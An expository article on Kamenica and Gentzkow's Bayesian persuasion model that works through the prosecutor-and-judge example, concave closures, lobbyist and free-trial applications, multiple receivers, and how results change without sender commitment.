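# Kamenica and Gentzkow's Bayesian persuasion model

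## What is the model, and how does the prosecutor persuade a rational judge?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how one person, the sender, can change another person's decision purely by choosing what evidence will exist. The sender cannot pay, threaten or lie to this other person, the receiver. The receiver is fully rational. She knows what the sender wants and how he arranged the evidence, and she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The name comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), an article by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, two economists at the University of Chicago. *Information Design* (2019), Bergemann and Morris's survey of the large literature that grew out of the article, lists applications to school grades, voter mobilization, traffic routing and stress tests for banks.

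The article opens with the case of a prosecutor and a judge, which *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calls the field's "workhorse example". Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that he designed the investigation to win as many convictions as possible. She reasons correctly and still convicts 60 percent of defendants.

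### The order of moves

The state is the unknown fact that matters to the decision. Here it has two possible values, guilty and innocent, though the theory allows any finite number. The prior is the probability that each side gives to a state before seeing any evidence, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor and judge share a prior of 0.3 for guilt.

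In the model, a signal is a rule that sets, for every state, the probability of each result the investigation could produce. Kamenica and Gentzkow write π(s|ω) for the probability of result s when the state is ω. The result that occurs is called the signal realization. The prosecutor chooses a signal by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

The game then runs like this:

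1. The sender openly chooses a signal, before anyone knows the state.
2. Chance settles the state according to the prior, and neither side sees it.
3. The signal produces a realization, with probabilities that depend on the state.
4. The receiver sees both the realization and the signal that the sender chose, and forms her posterior.
5. She takes whichever action is best for her given that posterior. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers.

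A real defendant is guilty or innocent before the prosecutor orders any tests, but what matters is that the prosecutor does not know which when he chooses them. Bergemann and Morris add that the prosecutor never has to find out. He only needs a procedure whose results depend on the truth, just as a doctor can order a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has. The law obliges him to report the full result, so he cannot hide one he dislikes.

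In the fourth step the receiver uses Bayes' rule:

μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) μ_0(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s|ω′) μ_0(ω′)

Here μ_0 is the prior and μ_s is the posterior after result s. The top of the fraction is the share of all cases in which ω is true and s turns up. The bottom is the share of all cases in which s turns up, whatever the truth.

The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when her posterior for guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. With only the prior of 0.3, the judge acquits, so acquittal is her default action.

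Kamenica and Gentzkow first circulated the idea in November 2009 in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They studied "persuasion mechanisms", each of which combined a signal with a schedule of costs for sending particular messages. They dropped the message costs in the article published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2011. Two similar economic models had appeared by then. In *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo modeled a leader who influences a decision-maker by choosing when to stop gathering public evidence, with two states and evidence that arrives in small symmetric pieces. In *Optimal Information Disclosure* (2010), Rayo and Segal modeled a sender who profits by giving the same rating to profitable but less relevant products and to relevant but less profitable ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow allowed any preferences,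 prior and signal. The mathematical technique is older, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces it to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games.

### One hundred defendants

A judge faces 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, and cannot tell them apart. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's probability that each is guilty stays at 0.3, and she acquits them all. If he orders a test that reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty.

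The second policy gets the prosecutor fewer convictions than he could have, because the judge is certain about the people she convicts when a belief of 0.5 would be enough. He can get more by choosing a less precise test, one that puts some innocent defendants in the same group as the guilty. Suppose 10 innocent defendants join the 30 guilty ones, making a group of 40. The judge's posterior for each is now 3/4, so she still convicts, as the textbook treatment in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out, and the prosecutor gains 10 convictions. He can keep adding innocent defendants until the group holds 30 of them, where the posterior is exactly 0.5. With a 31st, it would fall to 30/61 and the judge would acquit all 61.

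The prosecutor's best signal has two results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label g and i. A guilty defendant always gets g. An innocent one gets g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. Suppose, for example, that the culprit left blood at the scene of a type that three people in seven share. Blood typing will match every guilty defendant and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The prosecutor orders blood typing instead of a DNA test because a DNA test would separate the guilty from the innocent. He then reports the result truthfully.

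| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | All convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The figure of 60 percent is a share of all defendants. Among the innocent the conviction rate is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this signal is the best one by asking how the prosecutor could improve on any other. First, if a test sometimes gives i to a guilty defendant, who then goes free, the prosecutor could change it to give g instead. This makes g both more frequent and stronger evidence of guilt, so the judge is at least as willing to convict on it, and the prosecutor gets more convictions. The best test therefore never acquits a guilty defendant.

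If the judge strictly prefers to convict when she sees g, as in the group of 40 above, the prosecutor can move a few more innocent defendants from i to g. Her belief that a defendant with g is guilty would drop a little, but she would still convict, so there would be more convictions. The prosecutor can keep doing this until she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when she sees g. If every guilty defendant gets g, that happens when 30 of the 70 innocent defendants also get g.

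An investigation with a dozen possible results would not help the prosecutor either. The judge convicts after a given result only if at least half of the defendants with that result are guilty. Only 30 defendants are guilty, so she can never convict more than 60.

### What the judge gets out of it

The judge's verdict is correct in 70 cases out of 100 under the prosecutor's signal, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. With no evidence, she is also correct in 70 cases, because she acquits everyone and 70 are innocent. The signal only changes her 30 mistakes from acquitting guilty people to convicting innocent ones.

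The judge cannot end up worse off than with no evidence because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes, a rational receiver can always ignore the signal and play her default action. Here she gains nothing either, because the prosecutor designed the signal to leave her indifferent when she convicts. She acquits after i, as she would have done anyway, and convicts after g, when acquitting would have served her equally well. The evidence is informative, since it moves her belief from 0.3 to either 0 or 0.5, but it never leads her to a verdict that she strictly prefers to her default.

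Being suspicious of the prosecutor does not protect the judge. She knows his motives, but she can infer nothing about the defendant from them, because the prosecutor chose the test without knowing who was guilty. As Brocas and Carrillo (2005) explain in *A Theory of Influence*, the working paper behind their 2007 article, someone's silence is a clue if he is withholding information, but not if he has chosen not to look for it. The judge would do better if she could commit in advance to acquitting anyone about whom she had the slightest doubt, because the prosecutor would then have to order the DNA test. In the model she cannot commit, and she decides last, case by case, when the blood typing is the only evidence available.

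Even odds are a low bar for a criminal conviction, and the prosecutor gains less from persuasion when the bar is higher. A judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal will convict only if the posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best signal then yields 30/0.9, or about 33, convictions, and about 3 of those convicted are innocent. This is still about 3 more convictions than the fully revealing test yields, compared with 30 more when the judge requires only even odds.

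### Ties

All 60 convictions depend on the judge convicting when she is exactly indifferent, but the prosecutor loses little if she requires a slightly higher posterior. If she needs a posterior of 0.51, the 30 guilty defendants must make up 51 percent of the people she convicts. The total is then 30/0.51, or about 59, which is roughly one fewer conviction per hundred cases.

If the judge acquits at exactly 0.5 and convicts at anything above it, the prosecutor can get as close to 60 as he likes but never reach it. He then has no best signal, because for every signal there is another that does slightly better. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave this problem in 2009 as one reason for assuming that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. Their other reason was that a receiver who broke ties differently under different arrangements could create an apparent gain from persuasion that had nothing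 to do with the evidence.

The tie-breaking rule can matter much more in other cases. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) gave the judge two ways to convict, a life sentence and the death penalty, and made her indifferent between them. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from an execution. They used a prior of 0.25. With the prior of 0.3 used here, the signal described above gives him an expected payoff of 0.6 if the judge breaks ties in his favor and −0.6 if she breaks them against him. In the second case, he does best to reveal nothing.

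The problem there is that the two sentences tie at every belief, so no evidence can make the judge strictly prefer the one the prosecutor wants. Lipnowski and colleagues proved that in models with finitely many states and actions, the sender gets the same payoff however the receiver breaks ties, if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. Almost all finite models meet this condition, including the original example, where conviction is the judge's only best choice when her probability of guilt is above 0.5 and acquittal is her only best choice when it is below 0.5.

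### From signals to beliefs

Adjusting one test at a time is a workable way to find the best investigation when there are two states and two verdicts. For the general problem, Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender choose the posterior beliefs and how often each one occurs, because a signal matters to him only through the beliefs it produces. They write τ for this distribution of posteriors. The prosecutor's best signal produces a posterior probability of guilt of 0 with probability 0.4 and of 0.5 with probability 0.6.

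The prosecutor can only choose a distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausible. He would like the judge to hold a belief of 0.5 about every defendant, but then she would think 50 out of 100 are guilty when she knows the number is 30. His actual distribution meets this condition, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A fully revealing test also meets it, with probability 0.7 on a posterior of 0 and 0.3 on a posterior of 1.

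Bayes' rule requires that a receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to her prior for any signal she understands. Evidence that sometimes raises her belief must therefore sometimes lower it. The prosecutor gains because a fall in the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt him, as she would have acquitted anyway, while a rise to 0.5 wins him the case.

The first proposition in the article establishes the converse, which is the more surprising half: Bayes plausibility is the only restriction. Pick any distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior, and there is a signal that produces it. The proof supplies the recipe:

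π(s|ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / μ_0(ω)

Bayes' rule can be used in reverse to work out from the posteriors how likely each result is in each state. Multiplying μ_s(ω), the posterior probability of state ω after result s, by τ(μ_s), the probability of that posterior, gives the probability that both s and ω occur. Dividing by the prior probability of ω gives the probability of s given ω. For each state, these probabilities add up to 1 across the results because the average posterior equals the prior.

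The recipe recovers the prosecutor's test from his target beliefs. He wants the judge's posterior probability of guilt to be either 0 or 0.5. These must average to the prior of 0.3, so the higher one has to occur with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For an innocent defendant, who has a prior probability of 0.7, the test returns g with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 and i with probability 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7. For a guilty one, it returns g with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and i with probability 0.

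Proposition 1 also limits how complicated a signal needs to be. The sender can get any achievable payoff with a signal whose results are recommended actions that the receiver is willing to follow. Suppose an investigation has three possible results, and the judge would convict at two of them, with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9. The prosecutor can merge these two results into one, "convict". The judge's posterior after it is an average of 0.6 and 0.9, so she still convicts, and the same defendants go to prison. In the two-result signal, g is in effect a recommendation to convict and i a recommendation to acquit.

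Bergemann and Morris build their whole treatment on such recommendations. They require that the receiver be willing to follow them, a condition they call obedience, and apply it to a government that wants a firm to invest, a problem with the same structure as the prosecutor's. For the judge, let p be the probability that the prosecutor's procedure recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and q the probability when he is innocent. She obeys a recommendation to convict if 0.3p ≥ 0.7q. The prosecutor maximizes 0.3p + 0.7q subject to that inequality, which again gives p = 1 and q = 3/7. The objective and the constraint are both linear, so a computer can solve much larger cases by standard methods.

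Kamenica and Gentzkow work with the receiver's beliefs. They write v̂(μ) for the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 when μ, the judge's probability of guilt, is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Proposition 1 reduces the design of evidence to a problem about the shape of v̂. The most the prosecutor can expect from any investigation is the highest average of v̂ over all distributions of posteriors that average to the prior.

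## When does persuasion pay, and how is the best signal found?

The prosecutor can find that highest average by graphing v̂(μ) against μ. The graph is a single step from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5.

A test with two possible results leaves the judge with one of two posteriors, and each posterior is a point on the graph. The two posteriors must average to 0.3, so the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points. For a fully revealing test, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.3. For his best test, the line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), which is twice as steep, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

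### The concave closure

The general version of this line is the concave closure of v̂, which Kamenica and Gentzkow write as V. It is the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂ everywhere, where a concave function is one whose graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of v̂. In symbols,

V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v̂) }

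Here co(v̂) is the convex hull of the graph of v̂, which is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph.

Corollary 2 in the article is that the best signal gives the sender an expected payoff of V(μ_0), so he gains from persuasion if and only if V(μ_0) is greater than v̂(μ_0). No signal can give him more, because every signal produces posteriors that average to the prior. His expected payoff is therefore an average of the values of v̂ at those posteriors, and V(μ_0) is the highest such average. He can reach V(μ_0) by choosing the posteriors that give this average and using the recipe in Proposition 1 to build a signal that produces them. A best signal exists because the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor, which puts the corner of the step, (0.5, 1), on the graph in the judge example.

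In the judge example, V(μ) is 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5 and 1 for higher beliefs. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6 and v̂ is 0, so the investigation raises the prosecutor's expected payoff by 0.6. He could get 20 convictions per hundred defendants if 10 percent were guilty, and 80 if 40 percent were guilty.

The ends of the line are the posteriors that the best signal produces. With two states the sender never needs more than two posteriors, but with many states he may need more messages than he can send. Aybas and Turkel (2020), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, studied a sender who can use only k messages. He can then average at most k points on the graph, and the highest such average replaces V. They proved that one more message can add at most 2/(k − 1) times his payoff with k, so a sender with 11 messages gains at most 20 percent from a twelfth.

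Aumann and Maschler, who called V the concavification of v̂, developed the method for a different problem, in which two players repeat the same zero-sum game forever and only one knows which of several possible games it is. Neither observes the payoffs along the way, and each cares only about the long-run average. The informed player's early moves don't affect that average, so he can use them purely as a signal, choosing them at random with probabilities that depend on the true game. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, Aumann and Maschler's analysis uses Nash equilibrium, which implicitly lets him commit to those probabilities. He then faces the same problem as the prosecutor, choosing how to spread the other player's beliefs around a fixed prior.

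### All or nothing

The sender can skip the construction when v̂ curves the same way throughout. If v̂ is strictly concave, the line between any two points on its graph lies below the graph, so spreading out the receiver's beliefs lowers the sender's expected payoff, and he should reveal nothing. If v̂ is strictly convex, he gains from spreading them as far as possible, so he should reveal everything.

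Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The politician chooses a policy a between 0 and 1. The state ω is the policy that would be best for society, and her payoff is −(a − ω)², so she sets a equal to her expected value of ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed policy above 1 that his backers favor. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his ideal moves with the truth. His payoff is minus the squared distance between a and that ideal, which works out as

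v̂(μ) = constant + (2α − 1)(E[ω])²

The "constant" contains terms in E[ω] and E[ω²]. These vary with the politician's belief, but their averages across the possible results are the same for every study, so the lobbyist can ignore them.

The square of E[ω] is convex, so its average rises as the politician's possible estimates spread apart. Suppose the best policy is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With no study, her estimate is 0.5, whose square is 0.25. With a fully revealing study, her estimate is either 0 or 1, and the average square is 0.5. Full disclosure therefore changes the lobbyist's payoff by 0.25(2α − 1), which is a gain of 0.15 if α is 0.8 and a loss of 0.15 if α is 0.2. In general, he commissions a fully revealing study when α is above 1/2 and no study when it is below. At 1/2, he is indifferent among all studies.

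How extreme the lobbyist's backers are doesn't affect which study he should choose. A higher ω\* lowers his expected payoff, but by the same amount under every study.

The lobbyist never commissions a partly informative study, although industry-funded research often seems to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience for such research may not be fully rational, that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or that real payoffs have a different shape from the lobbyist's in the model. The prosecutor's payoff, for example, is a step function of the judge's belief, and he does best with a test that reveals only part of the truth.

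### Without a graph

Nobody can graph v̂ when there are more than three states, so Kamenica and Gentzkow looked for conditions a sender could check directly from preferences and the prior. Proposition 2 uses two such conditions.

The sender can benefit from persuasion only if there is information he would share. This means that for some belief μ, a sender who privately held it would rather tell the receiver than let her take her default action. Formally, v̂(μ) exceeds his expected payoff from the default action at μ. A judge with a prior of 0.6 that the defendant is guilty convicts everyone by default, so the prosecutor has no information he would share. Any test that could change her decision would reduce convictions, and a fully revealing one would reduce them from 100 to 60 out of 100. In the graph, V and v̂ are both 1 at 0.6.

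The other condition is that the receiver prefers her default action to every alternative by some positive margin. If both conditions hold, the sender benefits from persuasion. The proof uses a belief that the sender would like to share and a second belief a small step from the prior in the opposite direction. In the judge example, where the prior is 0.3, these beliefs could be 0.5 and 0.25. A signal that produces 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 with probability 0.8 is Bayes plausible, since the beliefs average to the prior (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3). The judge still acquits at 0.25, so the prosecutor loses nothing there, and he gets 20 convictions instead of none. He therefore gains from this signal, although it isn't his best one.

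The argument also works when the sender cares about the state. If the receiver's action is fixed, his expected payoff is linear in the belief, so spreading beliefs around the prior doesn't change his average payoff. He therefore loses nothing at the nearby belief, where the receiver still takes her default action, and gains at the other belief, where she switches to an action he prefers.

When the receiver has finitely many actions, the margin exists for almost every prior, because she is indifferent only at isolated borderline beliefs. The politician has a continuum of actions, so any change in her estimate changes the policy. A lobbyist with α below 1/2 who privately learned that the best policy was higher than she expected would want to tell her. Without such private information, he shouldn't commission a study, because it might lower her estimate, and on average he would lose.

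### What the best signal looks like

Under the prosecutor's test, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits, and she is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. Both features carry over to other problems.

Proposition 4 generalizes the judge's certainty when she acquits. An action is the sender's worst if he likes it strictly less than every other action in every state. If the best signal leads the receiver to take that action, she is certain that it is her only best choice. Otherwise the sender could reveal separately a state in which it is not, and she would then do something he prefers. She may still be unsure of the state. A judge who acquits might not know whether the death was an accident or someone else's crime, as long as she would acquit in either case.

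Showing that the receiver is indifferent takes more assumptions. Under Proposition 5, if the sender gains from persuasion and the best signal produces a belief that gives every state some probability, the receiver cannot prefer her action to every other by a positive margin. With finitely many actions, she must be indifferent between her action and another. The same is true at any belief that leads to an action on which the sender cannot improve, meaning one he would strictly prefer at every belief where she does something else. If she had such a margin there, he could move that belief slightly toward the prior, where it can occur more often, without changing what she does. The proposition also assumes away a coincidence, which the slightest change in the sender's preferences would remove, in which he never strictly prefers the receiver's choice to some particular action but is exactly indifferent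 between them at a belief where she chooses something else.

The prosecutor can leave the judge exactly indifferent only if he knows the belief at which she will convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if he doesn't, Corollary 2 still applies, with v̂ averaged over what he does not know about her. Suppose her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She then convicts at belief μ with probability μ, so v̂ is a straight line, and every investigation yields 30 convictions per hundred on average, the same as no investigation.

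Suppose instead that thresholds cluster around 0.5, with a probability density that rises linearly from 0 at 0 to a peak at 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at 1. The graph of v̂ is now S-shaped, and the steepest line from the origin to the graph touches it at about 0.71. The prosecutor's best test groups about 12 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones, and roughly 83 percent of judges convict that group. He expects about 35 convictions, which is 5 more than under full disclosure, compared with 30 more when he knows that the threshold is 0.5.

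### When only the average matters

In many problems, the receiver acts on the expected value of the state, and the sender cares only about her action. For example, a consumer deciding whether to buy a car may care only about how well she expects it to suit her. The sender can then plot his payoff as a function ṽ of one number, the expected state, even if there are hundreds of possible states. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in Proposition 3 that the sender benefits from persuasion exactly when Ṽ, the concave closure of ṽ, is above ṽ at the prior mean.

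The height of Ṽ is only an upper bound on what the sender can get. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a firm decides how much a free trial will reveal. Suppose the product is worth ω to a consumer, where ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and her alternative is worth 0.75. Without a trial, she expects the product to be worth 0.5 and does not buy it. If the trial reveals ω exactly, a quarter of consumers buy.

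The firm's graph is a step at 0.75, and the line from the origin to the corner of the step has a height of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 at the prior mean of 0.5. But to sell to two-thirds of consumers, the firm would need the other third to have an expected match of 0, and hardly any consumers have a match that low. Buyers must have an average match of at least 0.75, and the largest group with that average is the top half, whose matches run from 0.5 to 1. The firm can therefore sell to at most half of consumers.

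The best trial tells each consumer only whether her match is above or below 0.5. Consumers with a match above 0.5 expect 0.75, just enough to make them buy, so the firm leaves them no expected surplus. Half of them have a match below 0.75 and would have been better off with the alternative. Consumers with a match below 0.5 learn that the product doesn't suit them. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the firm to a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy and so gains credibility with the rest.

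The graph of ṽ fails to give the exact answer because it uses only the mean of the prior, and two priors with the same mean can allow different signals. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out which distributions of posterior means a sender can achieve. They represented each distribution by the integral of its cumulative distribution function, which is always convex, and combined this with a theorem of David Blackwell's on comparing experiments. If F is the cumulative distribution of the state, between 0 and 1, and G is that of the posterior mean, the sender can achieve G exactly when

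∫₀ˣ G ≤ ∫₀ˣ F for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 1

A distribution that passes this test is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, meaning it has the same mean but is less spread out. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, credit the result to work by Anton Kolotilin and trace its mathematics to 1929.

In the product trial, the integral of F is x²/2. Selling to two-thirds of consumers would put a third of the posterior means at 0, so the integral of G would start as x/3. At x = 0.3 that is 0.1, well above the limit of 0.045. For the best trial, which puts half the posterior means at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the integral of G stays at or below x²/2. Between 0 and 1 the two are equal only at 0.5, where the trial separates buyers from the rest.

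This test works only when the state is a single number. Wang (2026) notes in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* that the integral condition has no direct equivalent when the state has several dimensions. Problems in which the mean is not enough are harder still, and Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) call them "far less well understood" in *Persuasion and Matching*. They proved that when the receiver chooses a point on a scale and has an expected payoff with a single peak, the sender always has a best signal in which each result leaves at most two states possible.

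### Closer preferences, less information

When a sender's and receiver's preferences move closer together, the sender may reveal more or less. The lobbyist goes from no study to a fully revealing one as α rises past 1/2. But the prosecutor reveals less if the judge's preferences move closer to his, so that she convicts at a posterior of 0.4 instead of 0.5. He can then get 30/0.4 = 75 convictions per hundred defendants. His test now reports g for 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30, raising the share from 0.43 to 0.64. This test is less informative because he could produce it by changing some innocent defendants' results in the old test from i to g. If the judge were willing to convict at 0.3, he would order no test.

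Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never does worse when the receiver's preferences move closer to his, because v̂ does not fall at any belief. His gain from persuasion can still shrink. If the judge convicts at a 0.3 probability of guilt, the prosecutor gets 100 convictions by default, so his gain from choosing the evidence falls from 60 to zero.

Whether the sender reveals more depends on how the shape of v̂ changes. Curello and Sinander found that, with two possible states, a change in the sender's payoff leads him to choose more informative signals at every prior exactly when the payoff becomes more convex in a loose sense. Roughly, if the old payoff never rose above the line joining two of its points, the new one must not rise above the line joining its own points at the same beliefs. Raising α changes the lobbyist's payoff in this way, but lowering the judge's threshold to 0.4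 doesn't change the prosecutor's payoff in this way. The prosecutor's old payoff never rose above the line joining its points at 0 and 0.5, but his new payoff is 1 at 0.4, where the same line is at 0.8.

### Several receivers

The method extends easily to several receivers in two situations. If each receiver cares only about her own action, and the sender's payoff is the sum of his payoffs from each receiver, he can solve a separate problem for each one. If he can only release information publicly, all the receivers hold the same posterior, and he can calculate v̂ from their joint behavior at each belief.

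Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for finding the best signal fails when the receivers care about each other's actions and the sender can tell them different things in private. Bergemann and Morris give an example with two firms and a government that wants as much investment as possible. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing earns a firm 0.55 in the good state and loses it 1 in the bad state, and each firm loses a further 0.05 if both invest. The government does best by privately telling both firms to invest in the good state and only one, chosen at random, in the bad state.

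A firm that receives the recommendation to invest believes that the state is good with probability 2/3. In the good state, the other firm also invests, and the firm earns 0.50. In the bad state, it invests alone and loses 1. Its expected payoff is 0, so it is willing to invest. If the government instead announced publicly that the state is good with probability 2/3, and both firms invested, each would lose 1.05 in the bad state. Each firm's expected payoff would be slightly negative, so they would not both invest.

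A firm can therefore act differently while holding the same belief about the state, depending on what it thinks the other firm has heard. The government's payoff is no longer a function of beliefs about the state alone, so there is no graph of v̂ to draw. Bergemann and Morris describe an extension of concavification that also tracks what each receiver believes about the others' beliefs, but it is much harder to use. They instead solve the two-firm problem by linear programming, with an obedience condition for each firm.

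## What does the commitment assumption require, and what happens without it?

The prosecutor wins 60 convictions only because the judge can take a blood match at face value. Economists say that he has commitment: once he has chosen a signal, he cannot change it or tamper with its results. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate this into three requirements. In the judge's case they are:

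- The choice of signal is public, so the prosecutor cannot order tests behind her back.
- He discloses every result, so he cannot bury a test that clears the defendant.
- The results are verifiable, so he cannot report a match that never occurred.

### Talk and proof

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and can tell the judge anything he likes. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. If some statement led the judge to convict, the prosecutor would make it about all 100 defendants. The judge would then learn nothing from it, her belief that each defendant is guilty would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit them all.

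The prosecutor does better if he can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, as in the disclosure models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. He can then prove the guilt of the 30 guilty defendants. To win more convictions, he would need the judge to convict when he offers no proof, but he would then stay silent about all 70 innocent defendants. Even if he also stayed silent about all the guilty ones, only 30 percent of the defendants without proof would be guilty, so she would acquit. He therefore gets 30 convictions, the same as with a DNA test.

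In the model's courtroom example, a prosecutor who knows the truth and can prove it wins half as many convictions as one who has ordered only blood typing. When the prosecutor could have proved guilt, the judge treats his silence as evidence of innocence. A prosecutor with only a blood type has no such proof to withhold, so the judge can't draw that inference.

### The case for the assumption

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong but argue that it is weaker than it looks. If the choice of signal is public and the results are verifiable, the sender doesn't have to disclose them. Suppose the prosecutor openly orders blood typing, sees the result in private and decides whether to show it. He shows every match. The judge knows he has a result, so she treats silence as a non-match and acquits. He still gets 60 convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for any preferences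 and prior, this game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who has used his best signal never wants to give the receiver more information. After a non-match the defendant is certainly innocent, and after a match the judge already convicts, so the prosecutor has no use for another test. The sender doesn't need perfect evidence either. If the most accurate test available makes errors, the state can be defined as that test's result instead of the truth, and the sender chooses how much of the result to reveal.

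Some real institutions come close to imposing commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. The prosecutor would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway, so the judge sees all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that the same rule could hurt the prosecutor if an unexpected witness came forward, since he would have to disclose evidence he never chose to create. Their other examples include schools that commit to coarse grades and medical journals that require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone.

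Drug trials also show how such rules can fail. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count of 4,209 trials that owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline. Companies also run trials after a drug's approval without registering them first. Data from such trials linked Merck's painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and Merck delayed releasing the data.

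When the sender can't commit, Kamenica and Gentzkow's model still gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain from any form of communication. For the prosecutor, that limit is 60 convictions. The sender may get far less than the limit. With cheap talk, for example, the prosecutor gets no convictions.

### Reports that can be rewritten

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, modeled a case between full commitment and cheap talk. The sender publicly announces a signal. With probability ρ, the receiver gets a result from that signal. With probability 1 − ρ, the sender learns the state and substitutes any result he likes. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

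Whenever the prosecutor can rewrite a report, he writes g. Suppose ρ is 0.8. He then rewrites the reports of 14 of the 70 innocent defendants, on average. If he ordered ordinary blood typing, which matches 3 in 7 innocent people, more than 30 of them would get g and the judge would acquit everyone. He can avoid this by ordering a more accurate test that matches only 2 in 7. Of the 56 innocent defendants whose reports he doesn't rewrite, 16 then match. Together with the 14 rewritten reports, 30 innocent people get g, and he gets his 60 convictions.

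As ρ falls, the prosecutor has to order a more accurate test, until the test never matches an innocent person. The remaining 70(1 − ρ) false matches all come from rewriting. The judge convicts only if there are no more than 30 of them, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, a report of g won't persuade the judge even if the official test is perfect, and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

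For any prior μ_0 below the receiver's threshold q, the critical value is

ρ = (q − μ_0) / (q(1 − μ_0))

With q = 0.5 and μ_0 = 0.3, this is 0.2/0.35 = 4/7.

Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden drop a "collapse of trust". They prove that a collapse occurs at some prior and some value of ρ unless revealing the state would give the sender his best outcome in every state. A collapse rarely occurs at ρ = 1, so a very small chance of tampering usually lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues attribute this robustness to the sender having only one possible equilibrium payoff under full commitment, as the prosecutor does.

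The judge gains nothing from the more accurate test, because the rewriting exactly offsets the added accuracy and she still reaches 70 correct verdicts. In other problems, the receiver does gain when the sender is less credible. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a central bank report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and a small one if it thinks the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4.

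With full credibility, the leader's best report produces beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, and the firm expects a profit of 0.25, the same as with no report. If ρ is 2/3, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to keep good news believable, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The firm gains because it now learns from bad news not to invest, whereas before, bad news left it unsure whether to invest at all. The judge cannot gain in this way, because the signal i already proves innocence.

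### When the judge sees only the totals

A judge who cannot watch the laboratory may still be able to count how often it reports a match. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a signal credible if the sender cannot gain by secretly changing which states get which results while keeping the frequency of each result the same. A prosecutor who has announced blood typing must produce 60 matches per hundred defendants. He could assign them all to innocent people and clear the guilty, but he wouldn't gain, because he gets 60 convictions either way. Lin and Liu prove that every signal is credible when the sender's preferences are state-independent, meaning that he cares only about the receiver's action.

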